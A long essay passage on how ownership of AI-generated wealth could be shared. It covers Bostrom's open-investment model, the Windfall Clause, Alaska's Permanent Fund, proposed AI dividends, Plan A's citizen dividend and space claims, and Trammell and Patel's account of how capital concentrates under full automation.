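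Bostrom thinks shareholding may prove more reliable than a scheme invented for AGI, because courts, investors and governments already know how it works. Wide ownership would also help protect AGI Corp from seizure, since any senators, foreign ministers and pension funds that held shares would lose money. Multinationals use the same tactic in countries with weak courts, where they bring in prominent local families as co-investors. A rival government that shares in the profits has less reason to race or sabotage the company, though it probably wouldn't give up its own AI projects.

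People outside the United States could own shares privately or through pension funds and sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds). Governments, charities and religious organizations could also buy shares on behalf of people too poor to invest.

Bostrom would back up these foreign claims with physical leverage. AGI Corp could put data centres in several countries, which could seize them as a last resort if the United States broke its promises. He also suggests giving countries cryptographic keys to the American data centres. Suppose ten countries each hold a key, and the machines run only while at least four of them keep sending a signed message. At least seven countries would then have to stop sending it to shut AGI Corp down.

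### A Manhattan Project, a CERN or an Intelsat

The case for open investment depends heavily on the alternative. Some people want the US government to build AGI itself, as it built the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project. Bostrom points out that this would exclude the 95.8% of the world's population who live elsewhere. Americans might not have much say either. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman, the vice president, learned of it only after Franklin Roosevelt died. Under open investment, a dangerous plan would need the agreement of both the company and the government, which Bostrom calls a kind of dual veto.

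An international AGI project could be fairer. One model is CERN, the physics laboratory that European states run jointly. But such a project would need huge public funding and years of negotiation, and it would have to keep its work secret while employing staff from many countries. Bostrom also doubts that the companies and governments now in the lead would agree to it.

Intelsat, an intergovernmental satellite consortium, is closer to Bostrom's proposal. Its member countries held shares, voted roughly in proportion to their investment and use of the system, and earned a return. But it had no private investors with their own money at stake, who might have resisted a seizure by the host government. It also didn't stop the Soviet Union from launching a rival, Intersputnik. Bostrom accepts that governments might see an AGI version of Intelsat as more legitimate than a foreign company, and might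 find it easier to shield their profits from American taxes.

He also compares how unequal the two arrangements would be. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, 4.2% of the world's people would hold claims, so the Gini coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership, which makes open investment look less unequal. But if the true figure for shares is nearer 0.96, as the American figure suggests it could be, that advantage disappears. His argument about taxation is stronger. Many governments would tax AGI profits and dividends, and they could spend the money on people who own no shares.

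Whether people would gain more from a national project or from open investment also depends on where they live and what they own. An American with no savings would get a stake in a US national project but nothing from open investment, while a Brazilian teacher with a pension fund would get a stake through open investment but nothing from the US project. A single coefficient for the world does not show these differences.

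### Limits that Bostrom admits

Bostrom calls the model "very imperfect" and accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence per person. Even shareholders abroad might get the profits without access to the most capable AI, because the United States could restrict its export. If AI advances quickly, lawmakers will not keep up, and the outcome will depend on the values and competence of whoever holds the key positions.

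He also intends the model for the period before full superintelligence, not for the world afterwards. He hopes it would reduce conflict in the meantime and leave influence and profits more widely shared when people choose something better. This is a serious gap for someone who expects to live on dividends after full automation. Open investment might determine who owns shares when wages disappear, but it does little to help those people keep them.

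### Governments might seize the companies

Bostrom warns that a government might nationalize an AGI company, since such a company could earn enormous profits, become vital to national security and be blamed for millions of lost jobs. Defence contractors protect themselves partly by putting factories in the districts of important politicians, but an AGI company would employ few people for its size, so it would have less of this protection. Bostrom proposes reducing the risk through treaties, public pledges, assets held abroad and shareholders with political influence.

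Some readers replied that China already restricts foreign investors and that even the United States could not make believable promises on this scale. He answered that these objections affect how likely governments are to adopt the model, not whether it is desirable. He added that heavy demand for American bonds shows that investors still trust the country to keep its financial commitments. That demand is weaker evidence than it looks, because the need to borrow again gives a government a good reason to repay its lenders, and a government that controlled AGI might never need to borrow again.

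Protection against seizure could also hurt people who own nothing, since the treaties and foreign keys that stop a dictator from taking the shares could stop an elected government from sharing them out. He would allow some redistribution, such as an extra 10% tax on incomes above a trillion dollars, but he regards tax rates approaching 100% as confiscation. He would presumably accept a 32% capital tax, the rate that kept revenue steady in the earlier example, as long as it didn't single out AI companies.

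### People without savings get nothing

This is the most direct objection to any arrangement based on buying shares. Bostrom replies that the same people would probably have even less influence over the realistic alternatives, a private company or an American government project. Their governments could buy shares on their behalf, but 1% of Anthropic cost $15 billion at the offering price, more than the annual budget of many poor countries. A government that did buy a stake would also have to decide whether its citizens had any right to the income.

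He has another answer for scenarios in which AI makes humanity astronomically rich. If one slightly generous person owned 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1% of them, everyone alive could have about ten solar systems. He doesn't rely on this, because the rich may behave differently after such a change and the galaxies may not be available. It would also be a gift, not a claim on resources. Anthropic is putting 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which is likewise a gift because no member of the public can demand a payment from it. Inquisitr reports that the fund, staff pledges and company matches could together provide $156 billion for philanthropy.

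### Insiders might favour themselves

People who control a company can move its value out of the other shareholders' reach, which economists call tunnelling. Suppose executives who own 10% of an AI developer license its best model for almost nothing to a firm they own outright, and this shifts $1 billion of profit to that firm. They lose $100 million as shareholders of the developer and gain $1 billion as owners of the other firm. The other shareholders keep all their shares, but those shares earn less.

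Bostrom replied to this objection that government officials, university heads and charity executives also abuse their positions, so critics need a reason to think the problem is worse in companies. One possible reason is that a company's legal owners may be unable to dismiss the people in charge, as is the case for Anthropic's public shareholders. But an official in a secret national project may be just as hard to remove, so Bostrom's comparison has some force, although it doesn't help a pensioner whose dividends have stopped. An AI aligned to company law might refuse to draw up the licence, unless the insiders could also change what the AI obeys.

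Value can also leave a company through ordinary contracts. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the services. Both companies are also its investors, distributors and competitors, and Anthropic describes the resulting conflicts of interest as "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Buying computing power from a shareholder is not improper, but an outsider with 100 shares can't easily judge whether the price is fair, and the supplier is paid before the shareholders are.

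Pension savers control companies even less directly, because fund managers vote their shares. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street cast about a quarter of the votes at the large American companies in the S&P 500. Bostrom compares this to representative democracy, in which citizens also leave decisions to others. The comparison is generous, because savers can switch funds but do not elect the managers.

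### Profit might corrupt safety

A company that answers to investors may release a model before it has finished testing it. Bostrom replies that governments can still forbid this, and that directors have some freedom to put safety first, especially in a public benefit corporation, whose charter commits it to a wider purpose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated aim of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

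This works less well when several companies compete, since one that holds back may lose its customers to another that does not. A single company with a long lead could pause without that risk, but it would also concentrate power. Part of the model's appeal is that current AI companies and their investors would accept it, but one reader pointed out that strict regulation that cut their profits would weaken that appeal. Bostrom answered that they would still prefer government investment to being shut down or nationalized. This seems right about nationalization, but it doesn't show that they would accept a rule that made them lose their lead.

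Wide ownership might make companies slightly more willing to wait when going ahead risks a catastrophe, but only if small shareholders' votes are counted. A household with $50,000 of shares would lose $2,000 from a year without dividends, which is a small amount to give up to avoid a catastrophe. A founder with $20 billion in shares risks the same catastrophe but would give up far more money by waiting.

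A related complaint is that the model would enrich the people who created the danger. One critic declined to invest in Anthropic's first funding round to avoid adding to the risk of an AI catastrophe, and objects to giving founders and early backers extra ownership of the future. Bostrom replied that society should hesitate to confiscate what people earned under the existing rules, and that blame and higher taxes are better responses.

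### How wide the ownership would be

Open investment would probably do little to widen ownership within the United States. Americans with savings can already buy shares in most of these companies, and those without savings could not buy shares in AGI Corp either. Most of the gain would be abroad, where more people and governments could invest and have some protection against seizure. Ownership would be wide but not universal in rich countries, while most people in poor countries would still own nothing. A few very large shareholders would still own most of the value in both groups of countries.

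A small transfer of shares to the whole population would raise coverage more than a much larger public offering. Suppose the coefficient for American shareholdings is 0.95, and companies divide 5% of all their shares equally among the population. The coefficient falls only to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, because the other 95% of the shares are as concentrated as before. But coverage rises from 58% to 100% without anyone needing savings to buy shares.

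## Claims granted by law to every citizen

A law can give claims to people who have never saved anything. The 5% share transfer in the last example would do this. In 2026, OpenAI reportedly offered the US government a 5% stake in itself (Benzinga, *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*). At the June valuation of $852 billion, that stake is worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each of the roughly 340 million people in the United States. If each person drew 4% a year, they would get $5. For the stake to pay everyone $30,000 a year at that rate, OpenAI would have to be worth 6,000 times as much.

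People's security would also depend on the terms of the grant, including who qualifies, whether they can sell what they receive, and who can take it back.

### The Windfall Clause

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe, who later led the work on law-following AI, proposed the Windfall Clause with colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. An AI company that signed it would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever reached a sizeable fraction of world output. Nobody knew which company, if any, would get that far, so developers might accept terms early that the eventual winner would later refuse.

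Suppose world output is $120 trillion and the clause takes 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. A company with profits of $2.4 trillion would owe about $251 billion, or $31 for each of the world's 8.2 billion people. With profits of $24 trillion, a fifth of world output, it would owe about $8.2 trillion, or $1,000 each. Receiving $1,000 would transform life in the poorest countries but would not be enough to live on in a rich one.

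The promise also does not necessarily give any individual a right to the $1,000. It creates resource claims only if it specifies who the recipients are and they can enforce it.

In *The Missing Institution*, Anna Yelizarova argues for a more permanent arrangement, a global dividend system that would share concentrated AI wealth. Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, which works on this problem, wants planning to start before AI breaks the link between work and income. A global dividend could reach people whom every national scheme leaves out. But no world legislature exists to tax AI companies, so the dividend would need treaties or voluntary promises.

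One later variant of the clause would start collecting immediately by charging large AI data centres a few dollars per megawatt-hour of electricity. At $5 a megawatt-hour, a one-gigawatt data centre running all year would pay about $44 million, or 13 cents per American. The fee would mainly set up a way of collecting money that governments could use again when there was more to collect.

### Alaska's yearly dividend

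The Alaska Permanent Fund is the usual example of a public fund that pays people directly. Since 1976 the state constitution has required Alaska to put at least a quarter of its oil and mineral royalties into the fund. The state paid its first dividend in 1982, $1,000 to each person who qualified. A person generally qualifies by living in Alaska for the whole previous year and intending to stay. Children can qualify, and so can many non-citizens who live there lawfully. People lose the dividend if they move away for good or are sentenced to prison for a felony.

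Residents don't own shares in the Alaska Permanent Fund, so an Alaskan who has a bad year can spend that year's cheque but can't sell a stake in the fund to a bank.

However, the constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. In 2016, after oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for dividends, so each person got $1,022 instead of the roughly $2,050 the usual formula would have given. State senator Bill Wielechowski sued, but Alaska's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the dividend needs a yearly appropriation, like other spending, and that the governor could veto it. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, worth less than a third of the first one after inflation. Lawmakers drew about $3.8 billion from the fund that year and spent less than a fifth of it on dividends.

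Alaska's politicians cut the state's dividend in 2016 even though residents could vote them out. An AI that followed Alaskan law perfectly would have paid the lower amount.

### National funds for AI wealth

An AI fund could get its money from fees or from company shares. *The AI Dividend* (2023) proposes that companies pay monthly fees on the output of their generative AI. Every quarter, the Department of Commerce would divide the whole fund equally among all US adults. The fund would build up no capital, so the payments would stop within months if Congress repealed the fees.

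The economist and former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis (2024) would instead make large technology companies issue new shares to a public trust, which would pay the dividends to all citizens equally, because taxpayers and users helped to create the technology. To end this arrangement, the government would have to take or sell shares that the trust already owned, rather than just repeal a fee.

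In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a national fund in a 13-page plan, which Small (2026) describes in *Sam Altman Says AI Will Soon Cause Widespread Job Loss*. The fund, financed partly by AI companies, would give every American a stake in the growth AI brings and pay citizens directly. The plan would also shift taxes from payrolls to capital gains. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for an AI sovereign wealth fund too.

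Saunders reports in *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem* that President Donald Trump was exploring federal stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, and suggested that the public might get pieces of them. If the Treasury kept the shares, citizens would get an income from them only when Congress voted for one. If citizens owned the shares directly, they would have the same legal protection as other shareholders, but they could sell immediately.

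Public ownership can also be brief. The federal government took over the country's telephone lines in 1918 and gave them back about a year later (Fortune, 2026).

While running for Congress, Alex Bores proposed another AI dividend, to be paid only under certain conditions. His *AI Is Moving Fast* says that Americans should share directly in the gains if AI greatly raises productivity and concentrates wealth. CIP's *Built on Shared Knowledge* likens the plan to an insurance policy for workers who lose their jobs. Under such a plan, people would depend on whoever decides whether the conditions have been met, and an AI company might dispute for years that it had caused the damage.

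| Design | Who qualifies | Who gets nothing | Can people sell the claim? | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Whoever the contract names | Everyone else | Depends on the contract | The parties, as far as contract law allows |
| Alaska's dividend | Settled residents | Recent arrivals, people who leave, some prisoners | No, residents own no shares | The legislature or governor, each year |
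| *The AI Dividend* | All US adults | Children and people abroad | No, there is no share to sell | Congress |
| Varoufakis's trust | All citizens | Non-citizens | No, the trust owns the shares | The legislature |
| OpenAI's fund | All Americans | People abroad | No, the fund owns the assets | Congress |

### Universal at home

Even within one country, a payment to "everyone" can exclude many people. In *How to Fund Universal Basic Income by Taxing Consumption*, Santens proposes using a 10% value-added tax to pay more than $450 a month to every US citizen and green-card holder, including children. That covers about 320 million of the country's 342.6 million residents. The other 22.6 million would pay the tax on their purchases but receive no payments.

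A national fund would leave out far more people abroad. 12 Grams of Carbon, a blog, accepts that the United States could buy the winning AI company and pay its citizens a dividend, but asks how anyone else would escape poverty. Countries have usually grown rich by joining global supply chains, and full automation would leave a poor country's workers with nothing to sell to those chains. Its government could set up a fund, but the fund would collect little if all the profitable AI companies were abroad.

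If a country taxes its AI companies heavily to finance its dividend and other countries do not, the companies may move abroad and take the tax base with them. A fund that already owns part of a company avoids some of this loss, since its shares keep their value wherever the company puts its data centres.

### Plan A's dividend

The most ambitious national dividend is in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, published in July 2026. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction, and puts the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, hold it at roughly the level of top human experts from the mid-2030s, and delay superintelligence until 2040.

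The two governments also cap the production of robots and AI chips. Demand for both is enormous, so companies pay high prices for permits, including about $200,000 for each robot. The US government distributes most of the permit fees to all American adults as a citizen's dividend. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans still have jobs.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, says the dividend starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. The government pegs it to computing power because AI makes most other goods so cheap that ordinary price indexes are no longer much use. Alexander adjusts his dollar figures for this extreme deflation. Benzinga takes different figures from the scenario: $45,000 in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040.

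The plan can support every American adult even if its growth forecast is wrong by a wide margin. In the scenario, the US economy grows by about 80% a year for most of the 2030s, while one sympathetic reader expects 30–60%. If the dividend started at $45,000 and grew by 45% a year, it would still reach about $880,000 by 2040.

The dividend is more vulnerable to a failure of the agreement with China. The permits are expensive only because governments limit how many they issue, so the dividend could lose its main source of money if those limits ended. One of the scenario's creators estimates a chance of about 50% that the agreement would dissolve or badly weaken before 2040. In the scenario, the AIs begin an intelligence explosion in 2040, and the country would probably need to fund the dividend another way.

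Congress could also repeal the dividend, as it could any other statute. Alexander explains that the scenario assumes that America makes only good decisions, with trustworthy AI forecasters persuading voters and politicians to choose well. The plan can therefore show that a generous dividend is affordable, but it gives little evidence that a real legislature would keep paying it to people who no longer work.

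People abroad get much less. The United States pays about 4 billion adults in other countries an average of $1,200 a year, rising to $10,000 by 2035. China is excluded because it has its own AI boom. The first American dividend is about 38 times the first payment abroad, and by 2035 an American gets 100 times as much as someone abroad. With roughly 270 million American adults, the share of total payments going abroad falls from about 28% to 13%.

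Alexander says the plan gives other countries a share of the wealth even though it doesn't strictly need their cooperation, and calls this "a nice gesture for our utopian scenario". An adult in Malawi would be far better off than today but would have no vote in the country that pays them.

### Plan A's claims on space

For the period after 2040, the scenario discusses resources in space in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. Alexander says the team kept this material out of the main text because they feared that describing which auction to use for galaxies would put off Washington policymakers.

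The law could give everyone an equal share of the part of the universe that ships from Earth could reach, and let them sell it. By one estimate, that region holds as much matter as 20 billion galaxies the size of the Milky Way, or about 2.5 for each of 8 billion people. Nobody knows what those galaxies would sell for. If together they were worth as much as all the assets on Earth, each would cost about $25,000 and an equal share would sell for about $62,500. If they were worth 1% as much, the share would sell for about $625.

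Sales at the lower price might not last. The same estimate suggests that if galaxies sold for less than about 1% of the world's assets, whoever held power a thousand years later might declare the auction unfair and reverse the trades, or shoot down the owners' space probes.

The epilogue accepts that wealthy people would end up with much of space, because they could buy slices with assets they own on Earth. A reader doubts that this would happen on a large scale, arguing that equal slices would be worth so much that there might not be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell.

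This would be true if people demanded close to the long-run value of a slice. But someone who doesn't care what happens in a distant galaxy might accept a modest sum, and a buyer could offer payment in future output. Adults abroad, who get the least from the dividend, would be more likely to need the money than Americans with millions a year, so they would be the first to sell their only equal claim.

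### The objection to free sale

One critic considers the rest of Plan A far better than what will probably happen, but objects that free sale would create a permanent underclass. The critic thinks this is unacceptable even if everyone in that underclass is rich by today's standards, because resources in space would determine how long people live, not just how much luxury they enjoy.

A mind needs usable energy to keep running, whether it is a brain or a computer. A thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much of it as one galaxy, so they could keep someone alive for about a thousand times as long. A second million years of life might add as much as the first, unlike a second mansion, which adds little to most people's lives. If so, the usual reassurance that inequality matters less when everyone is rich would be wrong.

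The objection assumes that people can turn energy into years of life almost without limit, and that they want those years. Even then, the owner of one galaxy would live for an extremely long time. The objection is stronger for people who sell everything, since they would depend on Earth's resources or on someone's permission to use a galaxy.

The critic also worries about how people will behave before the allocation. If people expect their wealth when powerful AI arrives to decide their position forever, they have a reason to take reckless risks and oppose any safety measure that delays their gains. The supplement describes a related danger, that people who expect resources to be divided by bargaining power will compete for position instead of cooperating to reduce risk. The epilogue also proposes reserving 10% of resources for people who behaved altruistically. The critic expects people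 to game this reward and thinks most would still prefer to accumulate assets.

### Limits on sale

The critic would prefer to make the shares inalienable, so that nobody could sell one, pledge it for a loan or lease it for a thousand years. American law already limits transfers of Social Security benefits and most pension rights, and people can't sell their organs or sell themselves into slavery. The critic contrasts inalienable shares with Russia's voucher privatization, in which many people sold their claims cheaply.

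Under such a ban, the nurse in the earlier case couldn't exchange a galaxy she will never visit for medical treatment she wants now. A slice might be worth more as part of a larger project, but without sales the owners of the different slices would have to negotiate a joint arrangement. Courts would also have to catch disguised sales, such as a promise to hand over everything a slice produces. The law could let people sell each year's output once they have it, but not the output of future years. They would then have money to spend and still own their slices.

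A ban on selling claims protects people from buyers, but it could also leave them politically weaker against the state. Bostrom wanted influential investors to own part of AGI Corp because they would resist its seizure. If only the original recipients may hold claims, and most of them are poor, fewer powerful people lose anything when a government cancels the claims.

The supplement raises the less restrictive idea of a waiting period, though it calls this somewhat paternalistic. Owners would have time to learn what a slice could do and buyers to compete, so fewer people would sell for $625 what might later be worth $62,500. But a fund could pay the nurse today for a promise to transfer her slice when the period ends, so the law would have to void such promises too. If she is still poor at the end, she will have the same reasons to sell, though at a better price.

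The third remedy is to allocate resources in stages, and the supplement suggests distributing 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on. Someone who sold the first allotment would still be entitled to later ones, as long as the law banned selling those in advance. Forethought recommends delaying decisions on space governance for a related reason, to avoid forcing civilization onto one path before people understand the alternatives.

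The critic would allocate everything within 1,000 light-years first, then each further shell of 1,000 light-years through a later competition or civic process. The second shell has seven times the volume of the first, and the tenth has 271 times. Most stars in our galaxy lie in a thin disc, so the number of stars in nearby shells would grow more slowly than the volume, but the first allocation would still give away only a tiny part of the whole.

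Distributing unclaimed resources in rounds leaves more for people born later and gives governments a chance to correct mistakes. It also requires an institution that can protect those resources for thousands of years and then distribute them fairly. Winners of the first round could use their gains to increase their abilities and win the next. Equal shares per person would reward anyone who made a million copies of themselves before a distribution. The critic suggests treating clones as one person, but a parent who raised thousands of loyal children would be harder to deal with.

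### Against equal or collective shares

Some readers object to equal shares even if no one sells them. One doubts that humanity should give large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics, who might use them badly for a very long time. The scenario forbids slavery and torture everywhere, but a community could do a lot of harm without breaking either rule, for example by having its AIs keep its children faithful to a creed. Another reader replies that the obvious alternative is an all-out struggle over whose values prevail, and that agreeing to tolerate each other ended many wars of religion. The same reader thinks few dogmas would survive unchanged for more than a few thousand years anyway.

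Resources could instead be allocated collectively, without private shares. People could have AIs work out what humanity would want if it had thought for much longer and knew much more, then use all the resources for that. In principle this would include people who would otherwise have sold their claims. But a person's views after a thousand years of reflection might seem alien to them now, and nobody has a method for combining billions of such views that everyone would accept. Anyone who seized control of the process would also control every resource. With separate claims, one owner's bad decision would affect only what that owner has.

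The usual economic objection to equal shares, that people work and invest less if they can't keep the results, weakens under full automation. *In Defense of ASI Socialism* argues that if society becomes a million times wealthier, it should redistribute more, and suggests, with less confidence, that redistribution might stop harming incentives once superintelligence exists. A remote galaxy exists whether or not anyone is rewarded for it, although somebody still has to decide whether to use it or leave it alone. The paper considers redistribution unlikely after superintelligence arrives, so it proposes settling the matter in advance.

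### Whether an AI could enforce a right to support

An AI that can uphold property law could technically also uphold a right to support, since a rule like "pay every adult $2,500 on the first of the month" is easier to interpret than the law of trusts. Leaving people with nothing would therefore be a political choice.

An AI that follows existing law would protect property more strongly than government benefits. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, but it gives much less protection to benefits. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), Ephram Nestor had paid into Social Security for years before the government deported him for past membership of the Communist Party. A new statute ended old-age benefits for people deported on such grounds. The Supreme Court upheld the statute, ruling that workers have no accrued property right in their future benefits.

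A law-following AI would therefore object if Congress took Nestor's shares without payment, but would stop his pension on the day a statute ending it took effect. Lawmakers could narrow this gap by putting the right to support in the constitution or by giving people shares as private property. The AI would then protect the poor as firmly as it protects the rich, but only after people with political power had agreed to the change.

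Owners may not agree to a support law, because it requires them to give something up every year. Epoch AI explains how such a law could still be stable. If one rich citizen evades taxes today, the others in effect act together against the evader, because their taxes fund the courts and tax inspectors. They keep paying because they would face the same treatment if they stopped. Transfers to people who produce nothing could in principle continue forever in this way. But those people would contribute nothing to enforcement, so their income would depend on the owners continuing to enforce the tax on one another.

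The argument is also weaker across borders. An AI could pay a person in Malawi as easily as one in Ohio, but no legislature has authority over both the companies' profits and the Malawian's welfare. American voters might refuse to share the money. Or they might be willing to share it if other rich countries did the same, but the countries might fail to reach an agreement, and Malawi could then be left out without anyone choosing it.

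### People without claims

Almost any national scheme would leave some people with nothing, including residents without the required papers and citizens of countries with no AI income to tax. An adults-only dividend makes children depend on their parents, and a one-time allocation of shares leaves out anyone born afterwards. If claims can be sold, the group also includes people who have sold theirs.

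People without assets would depend on relatives, charities and governments that owed them nothing. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, such people live on small transfers and charity. Scott Alexander asks how a smart person could join the future class of capitalists, then adds "let's say it's so they can give to charity".

Charity might be enough if many people had something to give. Suppose 60% of a population hold equal claims and each gives a tenth of their income to the other 40%. Each person without a claim then gets 15% of what a holder earned before giving, or a comfortable $150,000 a year if holders earn $1 million. If only Americans hold claims and they give a tenth of that income to the rest of the world, each recipient gets about 0.4% of an American's income, or $4,400 a year. Wide ownership therefore helps even people without claims, if the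 owners are generous and don't favor recipients who live near them or share their religion.

Current efforts are tiny. BIEN (2026), a network that promotes basic income, reports that two nonprofits began paying $1,000 a month for a year to workers who had lost jobs, pay or opportunities to AI. The nonprofits planned to help 25 to 50 people and started with $300,000, enough for 25. They hoped to distribute $3 million in 2026 by pressing the big AI companies to contribute. BIEN says the scheme does not meet its definition of basic income, which requires regular payments to everyone.

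Larger gifts might become customary. Epoch AI describes a "philanthropic equilibrium" in which robot owners value one another's cooperation and will cooperate only with owners who make a yearly transfer to the rest of the population. Each owner gives because they would otherwise lose business partners. But the owners could just as well come to cooperate with owners who give nothing.

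## How a wide distribution changes when capital does all the work

Even if AIs uphold every property title, nobody steals, and most people enter full automation with at least a few shares, ownership could still narrow as people save, spend, invest and leave money to their children. Before full automation, wages work against this. People who own nothing can earn a living and save some of their pay, and as owners buy more machines, they bid up the pay of the workers who run them.

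### Why piling up capital used to raise wages

A bakery with one baker gains a lot from its first oven, less from a second and almost nothing from a fifth. But an owner with five ovens will pay well for a second baker. Capital and labour are complements here, because more of one makes the other more valuable. If the ovens could load, run and repair themselves, they would be substitutes for bakers, and the owner could keep adding ovens without hiring anyone.

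Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is roughly the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital. In the standard model with a constant σ,

capital income ÷ labour income = c × k^((σ − 1)/σ),

where k is capital per worker and c is a constant. Suppose owners start with 40% of all income. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so doubling capital per worker halves the ratio and the owners' share falls to 25%. If σ is 2, the exponent is one half, and the same doubling raises their share to about 49%. A hundredfold increase in capital would raise it to 87%, and a ten-thousandfold increase to 98.5%.

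The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow without limit, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. His argument requires σ to be above 1. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. So when the rich accumulated more capital, its return fell and wages rose.

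Full automation would remove this correction. A new robot would not need a worker to operate it, so robots would stay useful as they multiplied, and the capital share would approach 1. Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that production no longer needs people. This is a looser condition than human work earning almost nothing, because wages could still be high. They would still be a negligible share of income if, for example, they rose tenfold while the economy grew a millionfold.

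### Trammell and Patel's premises

Their forecast that the wealthiest would come to own nearly everything needs all of these:

1. Machines can replace labour throughout the economy, so nearly all income goes to owners.
2. People start with very unequal amounts of capital.
3. Some people persistently save more than others.
4. The rich can earn higher returns than the poor.
5. Fortunes pass from one generation to the next without wars or spendthrift heirs breaking them up.
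6. Governments do not tax large fortunes heavily.

The second premise is already true. The US Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If everyone's wealth consisted of shares in one fund that owned everything, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75 as capital's share of income approached 1.

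Inequality would probably rise further, because people own different kinds of capital. The poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. A cheap house near Kansas City is no use for making robots or running a data centre. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so little of a typical house's value comes from land that robot factories might want. Company shares should gain much more, and the rich own most of them. As an illustration, Trammell and Patel suggest an income Gini coefficient of 0.95, compared with the highest on record for any country, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014.

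### How differences in saving compound

Under Premise 3, ownership can become concentrated even when people start out equal. Suppose two groups of the same size each own half of all wealth and earn 20% a year on it. The thrifty group spends 1% of its wealth each year and the other group spends 4%, so their wealth grows by 19% and 16% a year. After t years, the thrifty group has (1.19/1.16)^t times as much as the other. After 50 years it has 3.6 times as much, or about 78% of all wealth, and after 100 years it has 12.8 times as much, or about 93%.

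The other group drew 4% a year, as the prudent household with $50,000 of shares did in the earlier example, and its wealth grew about 1,670-fold in 50 years. After 100 years, every member may still own something, in which case ownership is as wide as before measured by the number of owners, but the group's share of the total has fallen from 50% to 7%.

If both groups earned the same percentage return on their wealth and spent the same percentage of it, their shares would never change. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander discusses a forecast in which everyone has equally good AI investment advisers, so all fortunes grow at the same rate. This would preserve any existing distribution, including one in which a tenth of the population owns nine-tenths of everything.

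People with very little also can't spend the same percentage of their wealth as richer people. Suppose everyone needs $30,000 a year to live and capital earns 20% a year. A household with $150,000 can live on its returns forever. A household with $140,000 has to sell some shares in the first year, which lowers its returns, so it sells more each year and runs out in the fifteenth. One that starts with $160,000 has about $300,000 by then. Cheaper goods would lower the threshold, but anyone below it would eventually lose all their capital, even if they never made a bad investment and no buyer cheated them. For this reason, Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might have to limit how fast people can spend their assets.

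Even people who save equally and have the same investment opportunities can become unequal in wealth because they take different risks. Suppose an investment doubles or loses 60% of its value each year, with equal probability. Its average gain is 20% a year. But someone who puts everything into it typically gets one good year for each bad one, which multiplies their money by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 over two years, a loss of about 11% a year. Someone who invests a third of their wealth in it each year and keeps the rest in cash typically gains about 3% a year. One third is the share given by the Kelly rule, which maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. Trammell and Patel point out that if everyone saves at the same rate and some people invest in roughly this way, those people will almost certainly own almost everything eventually.

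### Investments that small savers cannot buy

Large investors can afford to study a private company whose value depends on secret technology. Small savers can't, so they would offer less for its shares, and the company has less reason to sell to them. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, according to Trammell and Patel. They expect extreme inequality to strengthen this trend. If a few people own nearly everything, a company gains little by listing on the stock market to reach everyone else's savings.

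The stock market listings of 2026 are some evidence against this, since anyone with a brokerage account can now buy Anthropic shares. But the public could buy them only after the founders and private backers had made most of their gains. AI could also make it cheaper to value companies or to pool small savings. Trammell and Patel would encourage this by making listing easier and letting some banks invest deposits more freely, though the state would then have to insure depositors against larger losses.

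A 2026 draft by Bond and Kremens models a related mechanism, in which unequal access to finance sorts people into capitalists and workers. A basic income would support people without capital, but it would widen ownership only if they invested some of it. Suppose a government takes 1% of everyone's wealth each year in the two-group example and divides the money equally. If people spend it all, the levy slows the growth of both groups' wealth by the same proportion, and the thrifty group still ends up with nearly everything. If everyone invests the payments, the thrifty group's share stops rising at about 84%. With a 3% levy, it stops at 68%. Paying the money as shares that people can't sell would have the same effect without relying on them to save.

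### Inheritance and lost fortunes

Young people now save from their wages and later live on those savings, and the capital they build up raises the next generation's wages. Without wages, children would depend on how much their parents owned and how much of it they passed on. If people also lived much longer, some might be poor for a century before inheriting a fortune.

Careless heirs have often lost their families' fortunes. Trammell and Patel expect people to guard against this with trusts that stop descendants from spending the capital, and AI trustees could follow such instructions more strictly than human ones. Foundations could also grow enormous. American law generally requires them to spend 5% of their assets a year, but a foundation earning 20% would still grow by 15%.

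Large families would divide fortunes, as Alexander notes, but fast growth makes division less effective at shrinking them. At 19% a year, a fortune grows 185-fold in 30 years, so each of four children would still inherit 46 times what the parent started with. Some rich people would also have only one child, or have no children and live a very long time.

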